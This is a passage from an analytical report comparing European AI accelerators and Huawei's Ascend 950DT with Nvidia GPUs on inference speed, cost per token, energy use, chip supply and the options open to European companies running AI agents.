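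Europa is commercially the most advanced of the accelerators. On December 3, Axelera and SiPearl announced a server that combines one Rhea1 with four Europa accelerators. *Europe builds its own AI server* (Peddie, 2026) reported that the first machines would ship within days and that wider sales would start in 2027. Axelera says it has more than 600 customers, but it already had over 500 in February, seven months before Europa went on sale, so most of them must have bought its older and smaller Metis chip.

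Axelera also has the most concrete language-model results, but they are only ratios. Axelera AI's *Europa AIPU* compares the chip with two unnamed competitors. On Llama 3 70B, four Europa chips produce 6.1 times as many tokens per dollar as one competitor and 3.2 times as many per watt. The figures come partly from Axelera's own tests. A slow chip can do very well on tokens per dollar if it is cheap, and Europa seems to be. Axelera publishes no price, but its image-recognition results of 13,168 images per second and 26.3 images per second per dollar imply a price of about $500.

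VSORA, another French company, is aiming at larger systems. Its Jotunn8 chip uses HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's B200 and GB300. *VSORA unveils Jotunn8 AI chip after EUR €40 million boost* (Harme, 2025) reports that the tape-out put Europe among the world's top three suppliers of inference hardware. That claim was premature, because a taped-out chip has yet to run a customer's model. GUC, the Taiwanese company that prepared the design for manufacture, exhibited the chip in May 2026 but gave no speed for any language model (GUC, 2026). VSORA took on a new investor in August to speed up deployment, but *Ardian Semiconductor invests in French fabless firm VSORA* (Evertiq, 2026) names no customers.

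The most ambitious plan is a rack that SiPearl and Semidynamics, a Barcelona company, announced in May 2026. SiPearl will supply the CPU and Semidynamics the accelerator, which uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone can use without a licence. According to Semidynamics and SiPearl (2026), the rack is meant for running large language models in the cloud and will be as dense as those of the leading global suppliers. Their announcement contains no delivery date, memory capacity or measured result.

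Fractile, a British company, wants to avoid the memory bottleneck by keeping the model's weights in memory on the chip. Total Telecom reports the company's claim that this could make inference 100 times faster and ten times cheaper than on rival chips. Fractile had no chip when it made this claim, so the numbers are predictions. In May 2026 it raised $220 million to deliver its first chips and systems sooner, according to UKTN's *Fractile raises £162.8m to boost AI inference chip development* (2026).

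On-chip memory is very fast but takes up a lot of silicon. The Groq rack described earlier, which also keeps the weights on the chips, needed 72 cards for a 7-billion-parameter model. At the same number of bytes per card, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need nearly 3,000 cards. Fractile will therefore have to fit far more memory on each chip, or connect a great many chips, to serve the models that agents use now.

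Openchip in Barcelona and Euclyd in Eindhoven are also designing AI accelerators.

### Why Rhea1 cannot replace a GPU

Rhea1 is a CPU, though it often appears in news about European AI chips. GeekRadar's *SiPearl and Axelera pair European chip designs in an AI inference server* (2026) explains that in the new server, Rhea1 runs the operating system and the customer's application, prepares the data, and sends work to the Europa accelerators. An agent's tools also run on CPUs, so Rhea1 could run them well.

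It does not have enough arithmetic for the model itself. Rhea1 has 80 cores, each with two vector units. With the fastest 8-bit instructions for this type of core, a unit can perform 128 operations per clock cycle. At an assumed 3 billion cycles per second, the whole chip reaches

80 × 2 × 128 × 3 billion ≈ 61 trillion operations per second

One Europa chip is rated at 629 trillion operations per second and one GB300 GPU at 5,000 trillion. If an agent loses its cache and a model with 32 billion parameters has to reprocess 100,000 tokens, this takes at least 6.4 quadrillion operations, not counting attention. At their full ratings, Rhea1 would need 105 seconds, four Europa chips 2.5 seconds, and one GB300 GPU 1.3 seconds.

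Rhea1 would handle decode better than prefill. HBM2E usually delivers over 400 GB per second per stack, and Rhea1 has four stacks, so its memory is probably faster than that of four Europa chips combined. A CPU like this could run a small model that gives short answers to a few users, but its prefill is too slow for agents that read long files.

### Why edge chips do not suit large agents

An edge chip processes data near its source, such as in a camera, a robot or a factory. These chips often run small models. ResNet-50, the image-recognition model in one of Axelera's tests, has about 26 million parameters and fits easily into Europa's 128 MB of on-chip memory. The chip then rarely has to wait for its slower external memory, so Axelera could save money and power on that memory.

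Large language models depend on that external memory. For every byte Europa can read from it, the chip can perform about 3,100 operations, compared with 625 on the GB300. Most of Europa's arithmetic would therefore sit idle during decode. Axelera's Server 250p card carries four of the chips:

| | Four Europa chips | One GB300 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Up to 256 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
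| 8-bit computing speed | 2.5 quadrillion operations per second | 5 quadrillion operations per second |
| Rated power of the chips | 180 W | 1,400 W |
| Llama 3 70B ceiling, one short request | 11 tokens per second | 114 tokens per second |
| Llama 3 70B ceiling, one session of 100,000 tokens | 8 tokens per second | 78 tokens per second |

For the forty-turn task, decode alone would take at least 36 minutes on the four Europa chips and under four minutes on the GB300. Five long sessions would fit on the card at once, but each user would then receive at most 3.4 tokens per second.

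Europa's low power consumption does not help with decode either. The chip is rated for three times as many 8-bit operations per watt as Nvidia's B200, but only a little over half as much memory bandwidth per watt.

A smaller mixture-of-experts model would run much faster. If a model has 120 billion parameters, uses 6 billion per token and stores each in one byte, four chips could generate at most 133 tokens per second for a single short request. That would be fast enough for an interactive agent if Axelera's software runs such a model efficiently. As with other mixture-of-experts models, the advantage shrinks as users are added.

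The largest open-weight models do not fit on one card. Even at four bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes up 276 GB, more than the card's memory. An operator could spread it over several cards, but they would have to exchange data over slow PCIe links, as FuriosaAI's cards do.

Europa's published uses fit these limits. Axelera demonstrates a search tool that uses a model with 8 billion parameters to find scenes in video from a plain-language description. Reformmed AI, which analyses hospital video, sees Europa as a way to expand a system it is already deploying with Axelera's hardware in dialysis clinics.

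### What Europe is installing

Mistral, France's best-known AI company, uses Nvidia hardware. According to Nvidia, Mistral's first deployment is already running "18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems", and Mistral is building a 44-megawatt data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel. A GB200 "system" could mean a rack of 72 GPUs, a module with two GPUs, or a single GPU. At the 2.17 kilowatts per GPU that Shan and colleagues use for the B200, 18,000 racks would need 2.8 gigawatts, 18,000 modules would need 78 megawatts, and 18,000 single GPUs would need 39 megawatts. Only the single GPUs would fit in a 44-megawatt site, so "systems" most likely means single GPUs.

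Mistral plans to have 200 megawatts of computing capacity across Europe by 2027. That is enough for about 92,000 GPUs at the same power per unit. The French cloud provider Scaleway also rents out Nvidia's B300.

Public supercomputers show the same dependence. JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, was Europe's first exascale machine, able to perform a quintillion calculations per second. HardverFokusz.hu's *Épül a Jupiter, Európa első exascale gépe* (2026) reports that JUPITER's GPU section has 5,884 nodes with four Nvidia GH200 units each, or 23,536 in total. A separate CPU section will have 324 Rhea1 chips, two in each of 162 nodes. Another 582 nodes in the machine use AMD CPUs.

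Peddie's statement that Rhea1 "already powers" this CPU section may be premature. Bull, the French company that builds the machine, had only received the first samples in September and begun to integrate them, according to ServerNews' *SiPearl поставила первые образцы европейского серверного процессора Rhea1 для суперкомпьютера JUPITER* (2026). The next European exascale machine, Alice Recoque in France, will pair SiPearl's Rhea2 with AMD's MI430X accelerators. Europe is therefore replacing some US CPUs in its supercomputers, but the accelerators, which handle most of the AI computation, remain American.

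### Location, operator and chip origin

Infercom, a company registered in Luxembourg, offers what it calls Europe's first sovereign inference service. The service uses accelerators and a managed platform from SambaNova, an American company. Chronicle.lu reports that the service is hosted in Germany and keeps all data storage, processing and model execution within the EU. Infercom planned the first rollout for November 2025.

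"Sovereign" here describes where the computers are and which company operates them. Both matter to customers worried about where their data go, but they give less protection against a supplier or government that stops deliveries, because Infercom would still need SambaNova for new hardware, repairs and updates. Under the Commission's framework, this dependence would limit Infercom's overall rating however well it scored on data protection.

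The SiPearl–Axelera server can more fairly be called European, since European companies designed both of its main chips. But SiPearl licenses Rhea1's cores from Arm, a British company, and Asian foundries make both chips.

Foxconn will manufacture Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems in the Czech Republic, and Bull will assemble and test them in Angers, France. The work will bring jobs and engineering experience to Europe, but Nvidia still controls the chip design and the software.

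### EU funding and its legal status

The EU helps pay to develop European chips and buys some of the finished products.

Axelera has benefited from both. In March 2025 it received a €61.6 million grant to develop Titania, according to BeBeez's *Axelera AI launches inferencing chiplet, supported by funding from EU’s RISC-V project* (2025). The grant came from the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers and fund research. The grant is part of DARE, a project that develops RISC-V chips in Europe and also includes Openchip. In February 2026 the EU's investment fund for start-ups took part in an Axelera funding round of more than €200 million. The European Innovation Council's *Congratulations to Axelera AI* (2026) calls the round the largest ever for an EU maker of AI chips.

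The purchases are part of the AI factories, a programme that gives start-ups, smaller companies and researchers access to AI supercomputers and expert help. In March 2026, EuroHPC JU ordered HammerHAI, a German system that mainly uses Nvidia's GB200 but has a smaller section with Axelera accelerators (EuroHPC JU, 2026). It was due to start operating in the second half of 2026, according to BeBeez. An April 2026 contract for IT4LIA, an Italian AI factory, includes an inference section with Axelera accelerators and SiPearl CPUs (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Contracts for machines in Luxembourg and Finland followed in July and August.

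These sections give Axelera a chance to show that its chips work in a large public installation. An AI factory can only partly replace a cloud provider for a company that wants to run agents. EuroHPC and the national partners allocate computing time on HammerHAI in proportion to what each has invested, while a commercial agent service has to be available to its customers at any hour.

The much larger AI gigafactories are at an earlier legal stage. Æther, a consortium that includes SiPearl and Axelera, applied in July 2026, before the Commission had opened the call for proposals, according to ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026). A group of eight large French companies has also submitted a bid, but applying entitles neither group to funding.

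Jon Peddie Research reports that Æther wants to start with 42 megawatts at two sites near Strasbourg, add 40 megawatts within a year, and eventually exceed 400 megawatts. The first site could open in 2027 if the consortium bought it by the end of October 2026. In early December the research firm still described the campuses as proposed.

A separate law, the European Chips Act, supports new chip factories and chip design in Europe and has been in force since September 2023. However, none of the accelerators above whose foundry is known will be made in a European factory.

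### Does inference give Europe an opening?

The argument for European inference chips rests on how inference differs from training. Training a leading model takes huge clusters and software for every kind of calculation. An inference chip only has to run finished models, and its speed during decode depends more on memory than on arithmetic. In *Semidynamics and SiPearl Aim for Sovereign AI at Rack Scale*, Harold argues that this favors Semidynamics, which designs its chips to keep working while they wait for data. He also notes that the HBM maker SK Hynix has invested in the company. Semidynamics' announcement lists a David Harold as its PR manager, so his assessment may not be independent.

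Inference can also run on many smaller installations. Titania is meant for the air-cooled racks that companies and laboratories already have, and Axelera AI (2026) promises the performance of a data-centre server for less money and power than a server with Nvidia's RTX 6000 cards. Many companies have no room for a liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs, and their internal agents may not need one. Titania could compete for these customers without matching the GB300 if its memory is much faster than Europa's.

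The main objection, which Harold himself raises, is that Nvidia's advantage includes its libraries, networks, developers and the systems its customers already own, and Europe "cannot policy its way around that". Running finished models needs less software than training them, but agents add requirements. GeekRadar's questions about the new server include whether Axelera's software can reuse the state from earlier tokens and how performance changes with simultaneous requests. Agents need the server to do well on both. DeepSeek and Huawei put a great deal of work into these problems on Ascend, and no European chip designer has a partner that serves models on the designer's chips at DeepSeek's scale.

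Mistral would be the obvious company to design a model around a European chip, since it develops its own models and will need tens of thousands of accelerators, but it has less reason to do so than MiniMax had when it designed M4 around the 950DT. MiniMax was working around shortages in China. Mistral can buy Nvidia's best GPUs, and would have to accept slower development and uncertain deliveries to help a local supplier.

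Low volume makes this harder to change. Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company sells ten thousand or a million, so a small producer has to recover more of that cost from each chip. Matching the memory bandwidth of Mistral's 18,000 GPUs would take about 720,000 Europa chips. Neither Axelera nor SiPearl publishes its unit sales. Public orders can give them a first market, but the AI factories reserve only a small part of their machines for European chips.

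European designers have the least control over manufacturing. Like FuriosaAI, they compete with much larger customers for foundry capacity and memory. They also depend on Asia for complete machines. Wang and Chen (2026) report in *SiPearl turns to Taiwan ODMs to bring Rhea-based servers to market* that in July 2026 SiPearl still had to persuade Taiwanese server makers to build systems that data centres could order. Customers could therefore receive a European accelerator late even if the chip is ready on time.

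## Cost, electricity and supply

An accelerator that does a third as much work as a rival is the better purchase if it costs less than a third as much to own and run. Judging by reported prices, Huawei's 950DT is probably cheap enough for the work it does to be the better purchase in China, but not elsewhere. However, not every Chinese company that wants it can get it.

### From throughput to cost per token

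An operator pays for an accelerator whether or not anyone uses it, so the calculation starts with the cost of one card for one hour:

card-hour cost = hardware price ÷ hours of life + power × (electricity price + building cost per kilowatt-hour) + staff

The hardware price includes the card's share of the server, network and storage, and the power includes cooling. The cost per token is then

cost per million tokens = card-hour cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second × utilisation)

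Utilisation is the share of a card's capacity that the operator sells. Halving it doubles the cost of each token, apart from a small saving on electricity.

Hardware is by far the largest cost of running a data centre. In a June 2026 breakdown, the US brokerage Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia's Rubin systems has about $7.9 billion a year in depreciation and $1.3 billion in electricity costs, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Bernstein treats staff costs as negligible because even the largest sites need only eight to ten people.

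That staffing figure leaves out the engineers who adapt models to the hardware. Ten engineers at an assumed $200,000 a year each would add about 1 cent per card-hour across 16,000 cards, but 23 cents across 1,000. A small Ascend operator therefore depends on code that others have already tuned.

### The cost of an hour on each chip

The main uncertainty for Ascend is the hardware price. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to above 250,000 yuan ($37,255), 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. That price excludes servers and networking. Bernstein estimated in June that the rest of a Rubin rack adds about 80% to the cost of its GPUs and HBM. The same proportion would bring the total cost per 950DT to about 450,000 yuan.

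Wind万得's *大摩：中国AI，3年回本* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's estimate that an eight-GPU Nvidia server costs about 8 million yuan in China, three times the US price. That is $149,000 per GPU in China and $50,000 in the United States, which is plausible for a B200-class server.

Ascend's power use is also uncertain. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300 and produces tokens at roughly a third of the rate. That implies about 0.7 kilowatts per card, compared with 2.17 kilowatts for a B200. The older 910C needs about 1.4 kilowatts in a CloudMatrix384, and this report uses that figure as the upper limit.

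The table assumes a five-year hardware life, 60% utilisation and electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Buildings and electrical equipment add about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, based on Bernstein's figure of $15 billion per gigawatt spread over 20 years. The throughput figures, from DeepSeek's results, are about 8,300 output tokens per second for Ascend and 19,800 for the competitor.

| | Hardware per accelerator | Card-hour cost | Cost per million output tokens |
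|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT in China, card price only, 0.7 kW | $37,000 | $1.02 | 5.7 cents |
| 950DT in China, with 80% added, 1.4 kW | $67,000 | $1.86 | 10.4 cents |
| B200-class GPU in China | $149,000 | $3.91 | 9.1 cents |
| B200-class GPU at the US price | $50,000 | $1.65 | 3.8 cents |

These costs cover only decode, and an agent service must also pay for prefill cards. The US estimate is a little lower than SemiAnalysis' figures for large cloud operators, which are $1.95 an hour for a B200 in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 1.6T · 每美元性能* and $1.86 for a GB200 in *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能*.

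The cost per token depends at least as much on the speed each user gets as on the chip's price. SemiAnalysis estimates that running DeepSeek V4 Pro on the B200 costs $0.20 per million tokens when each user receives 50 tokens per second, $2.34 at 94 and $5.69 at 138. The B300, a more expensive chip, costs 70% more per token than the B200 at 50 tokens per second but about 30% less at the two higher speeds.

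### The 37% threshold

DeepSeek applied the same token prices to both platforms, so its revenue figures of 117.9 and 318.1 yuan per card-hour also measure how much work each card does. Ascend is cheaper for the same work if

Ascend card-hour cost ÷ 117.9 < competitor card-hour cost ÷ 318.1

or, put differently, if an Ascend card-hour costs less than 37.1% of a competitor card-hour. This threshold applies to DeepSeek's mix of work. For prefill alone it would be 33%, and for decode 42%. 大G看科技 derives the same 37.1% and calls it an industry consensus that Chinese cards are cheaper than Nvidia's, but notes that DeepSeek has not published its costs.

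In China, the 950DT's estimated hourly cost in the table is 26% to 48% of the B200's, so it could be above or below the threshold. To stay below it, one card and its share of the server and network must cost less than about 330,000 to 380,000 yuan. At the card's September price, that leaves 80,000 to 130,000 yuan for the server and network share.

Bernstein's analysts find a clearer advantage for Ascend. According to 快科技's *CUDA护城河被华为+DeepSeek干掉一半* (2026), they calculate that an Ascend 950 cluster at 60% utilisation pays for itself in 11.4 months. 鉅亨網's *昇騰950DT* gives 18.1 months for Nvidia's system at Chinese purchase prices. If running costs are small, the payback time is the hardware cost divided by monthly revenue, so the Ascend hardware must cost

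11.4 × 0.371 ÷ 18.1 ≈ 23%

as much per card as the GB200's. This is close to the 25% that results from dividing Reuters' card price by Morgan Stanley's server price per GPU.

The payback times themselves are less certain. At DeepSeek's published revenue, 11.4 months of Ascend income would be about 736,000 yuan per card, and 18.1 months of GB200 income would be 3.2 million yuan. Both are about three times the reported hardware prices, so Bernstein probably assumed lower revenue. Morgan Stanley does assume lower revenue, with a GPU in China earning about 69 yuan an hour from selling tokens and paying for itself in 2.5 years. If Bernstein reduced revenue equally for both chips, the 23% figure still holds.

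Ascend's cost advantage depends on how much more Nvidia's chips cost in China than in the United States. 快科技 reports that a GB200 costs three times as much in China, and acknowledges that the GB200 would be cheaper than Ascend without this premium. By Bernstein's ratio, Ascend would lose its advantage if the GB200's price in China fell below about 1.9 times the US price.

By the table's estimates, Ascend is less profitable per card than the B200, despite its low cost per token. A B200 in China earns about 290 yuan an hour more than it costs, and a 950DT about 105 to 110, not counting the cost of developing the model. An operator who has plenty of money but can get only a few cards, or has little space for them, would earn more with the B200.

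### Prices outside China

The break-even price for an Ascend card is much lower for a European operator who can buy Nvidia chips at close to US prices. At SemiAnalysis' figure of $1.86 to $1.95 per Nvidia chip-hour, an Ascend card-hour would have to cost less than about 70 cents. At the September price, the card costs 85 cents an hour before the operator pays for a server, network or electricity.

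Huawei would have to charge far less for its 950DT in Europe than in China to compete on cost. Epoch AI considered $20,000 a reasonable guess for the price of the 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips would offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. At $37,255, the 950DT would offer only about half as much per dollar as the B300. Even a $20,000 price comes to 46 cents an hour, which leaves about 25 cents an hour for all other costs.

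Huawei has priced a chip this way before. When the Ascend 910B came out in 2022, it cost about $16,000, compared with $44,000 for Nvidia's H100, and had 38% of the H100's 16-bit computing speed, according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The two chips therefore offered about the same computing speed per dollar, but the 910B's slower memory and chip-to-chip links made it less useful for large models.

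The 950PR, a cheaper version of the current chip, could lower the cost of prefill. According to Reuters, it sells for just over 80,000 yuan, about a third of the 950DT's price. That is 24% of the US price of a B200-class GPU with its server share, below the 33% threshold for prefill. But the 950PR also needs a server and a network, which would probably bring its cost up to that threshold, and its slower memory may reduce its throughput.

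Many European companies will rent hardware instead of buying it, and will compare rents. Huawei's cloud division scheduled its Ascend 950 service to open outside China on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, for example, a 950DT would have to rent for less than $1.48 an hour to compete. Rising rents for US hardware help Huawei. 虎嗅网's *云厂商AI利润率提升逻辑分析* (2026) reports that by July, rents for the newest GPUs had risen by a quarter to a half since late 2025.

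### Energy per token

DeepSeek's charts make it possible to compare the chips when users get the same speed, about 138 tokens per second. An Ascend card then produces about 8,300 tokens per second and a B200 about 25,500. The energy that each needs for a billion output tokens, running at full load, depends on the 950DT's uncertain power consumption:

| | Energy per billion output tokens | Cost at 5 cents per kWh | At 15 cents | At 25 cents |
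|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT at 0.7 kW | 23 kWh | $1.17 | $3.51 | $5.86 |
| 950DT at 1.4 kW | 47 kWh | $2.34 | $7.03 | $11.71 |
| B200 at 2.17 kW | 24 kWh | $1.18 | $3.55 | $5.91 |

The near tie in the first and last rows is not independent evidence, because the 0.7-kilowatt figure comes from Cunningham's estimate that the two companies' chips use about the same energy per token. A meter reading from a working 950DT system would show whether that estimate is right.

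Electricity has little effect on the choice of chip at any of these prices. Producing a billion output tokens on Ascend in China costs $57 to $104 in total, so even the most expensive electricity in the table would be a small part of that. Cheap power in Inner Mongolia therefore can't offset the price of an expensive card, and high European electricity prices are not the main obstacle to using Ascend.

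Energy matters more where the grid connection is limited. If the 950DT draws 1.4 kilowatts, a ten-megawatt site would produce half as many tokens with Ascend cards as with B200s, whatever the cards cost.

### How much computing power Huawei can produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026 and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million accelerators. To compare the chips, it measures each in H100-equivalents, which are the chip's 8-bit computing speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Ascend 950DT counts as about half an H100.

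| Year and assumption | Huawei, H100-equivalents | Nvidia, H100-equivalents | Huawei as share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | 23 million | Under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | Just under 1 million | Nearly 100 million | About 1% |
| 2028, with smuggled HBM at ten times the domestic supply | About 11 million | Nearly 100 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very rapid growth in Chinese HBM | 12–18 million | No estimate | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

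The estimates start from memory because Epoch AI considers HBM the main limit on Huawei's production. For each year, its researchers estimate how many silicon wafers Chinese factories devote to HBM, how much of the resulting memory works, and what share Huawei gets. They then calculate how many chips that memory can equip, allowing five months from wafer to finished accelerator. They apply a similar method to Nvidia's share of the world's HBM.

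The exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap is large even allowing for error. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share in 2026 reaches only 6%, and if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output stays more than 20 times Huawei's through 2028. The smuggling estimate is speculative because it relies on unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors. The 2030 figures are a rough scenario based on assumed specifications for a future chip. For 2031, Epoch AI gives no output estimate and reports only Huawei's target of stacking layers of logic to match the transistor density of a far more advanced process.

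Computing speed is also an imperfect measure for agents. Memory bandwidth matters more in decode, and by that measure Huawei's share with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. DeepSeek's results also suggest that rated speed understates Huawei's output. If every Ascend chip did as well for its rated speed as the 950DT did in those results, Huawei's 2026 output would be equivalent to about 6% of Nvidia's instead of under 4%.

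### Yield and memory

Huawei relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make its chips. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does with the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC also loses more chips to defects. Blablová and Rahman cite 2025 reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips work, compared with 90% at TSMC on a similar process.

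Defects lower the yield of large chips most, because each additional square millimetre may contain one. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. With the same density of defects, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. This probably explains why Huawei reduced each of the chip's two computing dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950. By the same calculation, that raises the yield from 18% to 35%. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer provides more than three times as many working dies.

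Better yields don't help without memory to go with the dies. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, devoted only 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' forecast that this will rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and other chip designers also want this memory.

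Designers that buy HBM on the grey market pay several times what foreign buyers pay, according to Reuters, and this is the main reason for the price rises in September. Huawei avoids the problem in the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory related to the kind in phones. Epoch AI estimates that half of the Ascends made in 2026 are 950PRs and only about 320,000 are 950DTs.

It also expects those 950DTs to have 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB, with the same bandwidth, because shorter stacks are easier for CXMT to make. In the earlier example with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 64 cards, this would reduce the space for caches from 135 GB to 87 GB per card. Buyers should therefore check which version a quoted price covers.

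Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Huawei will be limited less by memory and more by its slower chips. It projects that the ratio of Nvidia's usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply to Huawei's will fall from 73 to 11, while the ratio of Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte to Huawei's will rise from about three to nine.

### Huawei's shipments in early 2026

中财网 reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, and that its share of the Chinese market rose to 28%. The article gives no source for these figures, but they are consistent with other estimates. To reach Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for the year, which matches a target reported by the Wall Street Journal, Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half. That would be a steep increase, though a new generation of chips was entering production.

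The market share is plausible too. 中财网 cites the research firm IDC as saying that domestic chipmakers had 41% of the market in 2025, and that Huawei had about half of that. Combined with Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 Ascend chips for that year, this implies a market of roughly 4 million accelerators. The figures for early 2026 imply the same rate, about 2 million in six months.

The 572,000 figure is little help in estimating the supply of the 950DT, the chip in DeepSeek's tests. Huawei did not plan to put that chip into its own cloud until August, so nearly all of the 572,000 must have been other models.

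### What DeepSeek's 16,000 chips could serve

In July 2026, a transcript leaked of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. Liang reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GPUs. Cunningham's article, published in August by the newsletter Tech Buzz China, estimates how many tokens such a fleet could process in a day, counting both input and output:

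| Models on the 16,000 chips | Theoretical capacity | After allowing for practical losses |
|---|---|---|
| Only V4 Flash | 24 trillion | – |
| Mostly V4 Flash | – | 11–17 trillion |
| Only V4 Pro | 6.9 trillion | 3.1–4.8 trillion |

The 11–17 trillion figure is therefore an estimate of capacity for a fleet that mostly runs the smaller model, not a count of what DeepSeek served.

Cunningham compares the V4 Pro estimate with an InferenceX result of 79 billion tokens a day for a GB300 rack with 72 GPUs. That is about 1.1 billion per GPU, compared with 190 to 300 million per Ascend after losses, so one GB300 would be worth about four to six Ascends. But the GB300 figure comes from a benchmark while the Ascend figure is calculated, and only the Ascend figure includes a deduction for downtime and uneven demand. Without that deduction, the ratio falls to 2.5. Cunningham points out that the Nvidia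 test also used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia's chips. The four-to-one ratio is reasonable for planning, but the evidence for it is weaker than DeepSeek's later test of one model on both platforms.

Cunningham's estimates are compatible with the much higher figure of 155 trillion tokens a day that 钛媒体 gave in December, because DeepSeek's cache supplies nearly all the input. By the earlier calculation, about 2,400 Ascend prefill cards could handle that traffic.

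### Good service during a shortage

A few thousand cards can therefore give DeepSeek's users quick answers while other Chinese companies wait for hardware. The 277-millisecond delay that DeepSeek measured covers only requests that reached its machines, so it does not reflect a hardware shortage. The signs of a shortage are rising prices, long waits for delivery and suppliers having to choose between customers. Reuters reports that Iluvatar CoreX diverted GPUs from its own use to supply ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

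One large order can take up much of the supply. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia for inference, according to TechNode (2026). The schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. The order is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects from 2026. At DeepSeek's revenue ratio, those 160,000 chips would do the work of about 59,000 B200s, fewer than the 92,000 GPUs that Mistral's planned 200 megawatts could power. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027, so its orders will probably grow.

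Demand for US chips also remains high even at three times the price. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If they were all B200s at 2.17 kilowatts each, that would be about 690,000 chips, with nearly twice the computing power of all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

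## The options of European enterprises

A European company can already run fast agents without sending its data outside Europe if it uses an open-weight model on Nvidia chips in a European data centre. However, it cannot use the strongest US models this way, because their developers do not release them for download, and it still depends on a US company for new chips. Rented Huawei Ascend chips would probably be fast enough too, but they carry more legal risk, and the only known site built for foreign customers is in China.

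### Speed, availability and price

| Option | Evidence on speed | Availability in Europe | Price or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model through its API | Median of 47 tokens per second in Claude Code, including the wait for the first token | Now | $2.10 for the forty-turn task at Claude Opus prices |
| Open-weight model on rented Nvidia chips | Many public agent tests | Now, from US and European providers | From $5.22 per B200-hour |
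| Open-weight model on the company's own Nvidia chips | Many public agent tests | Now, subject to delivery times | About $1.65 per B200-hour, before engineers' pay |
| Huawei Cloud's Ascend 950 service | DeepSeek's results on its own service | On sale outside China since November 30, with no known European site | No known list price |
| Server with European chips | Specifications too weak for large models | First machines in December 2026 | About $500 per Europa chip, before the server |

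The rental price comes from Spheron (2026), a GPU rental company that listed B200s from $5.22 an hour and B300s from $6.78 on November 12. Owning a B200 costs $1.65 an hour, about a third as much, but the owner also pays for nights and weekends. That adds up to about $14,500 a year, which would buy 2,800 hours of rental. A company whose staff use agents for fewer than 11 hours each working day therefore saves money by renting, if the provider takes the GPUs back every evening.

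The API is the simplest option, and the only one with access to the best US models. Even MiniMax's M4 is well behind them on long software tasks. For difficult work, a company that leaves US providers may lose more by changing models than by changing chips.

### What Huawei sells outside China

TechNode's launch report, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), lists no regions, prices or contract terms. Other reports give only hints about where the service runs. In June, Huawei was considering placing Ascend chips in Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026). Demand is strongest in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates, according to IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026). Huawei Cloud has a data-centre region in Ireland, but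 none of these reports places Ascend 950 cards there.

The best-documented site is in Shantou, on China's south coast. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) describes a cluster that cost 1 billion yuan and opened there in November for foreign customers. Huawei built it with several Chinese partners, and Guangdong Tianyima operates it, so it may be separate from Huawei Cloud's service. The cluster is beside a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. Customers abroad send their data to China for processing and receive the model's output, which is known as exporting tokens.

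Distance would not rule this out for agents. Light in an optical fibre would take about 90 milliseconds to travel in a straight line from Frankfurt to Shantou and back. Real cables are longer. If the round trip took 250 milliseconds, it would add ten seconds to the forty-turn task. If the cluster also matched DeepSeek's service, 90% of requests would still receive their first token within about 0.7 seconds.

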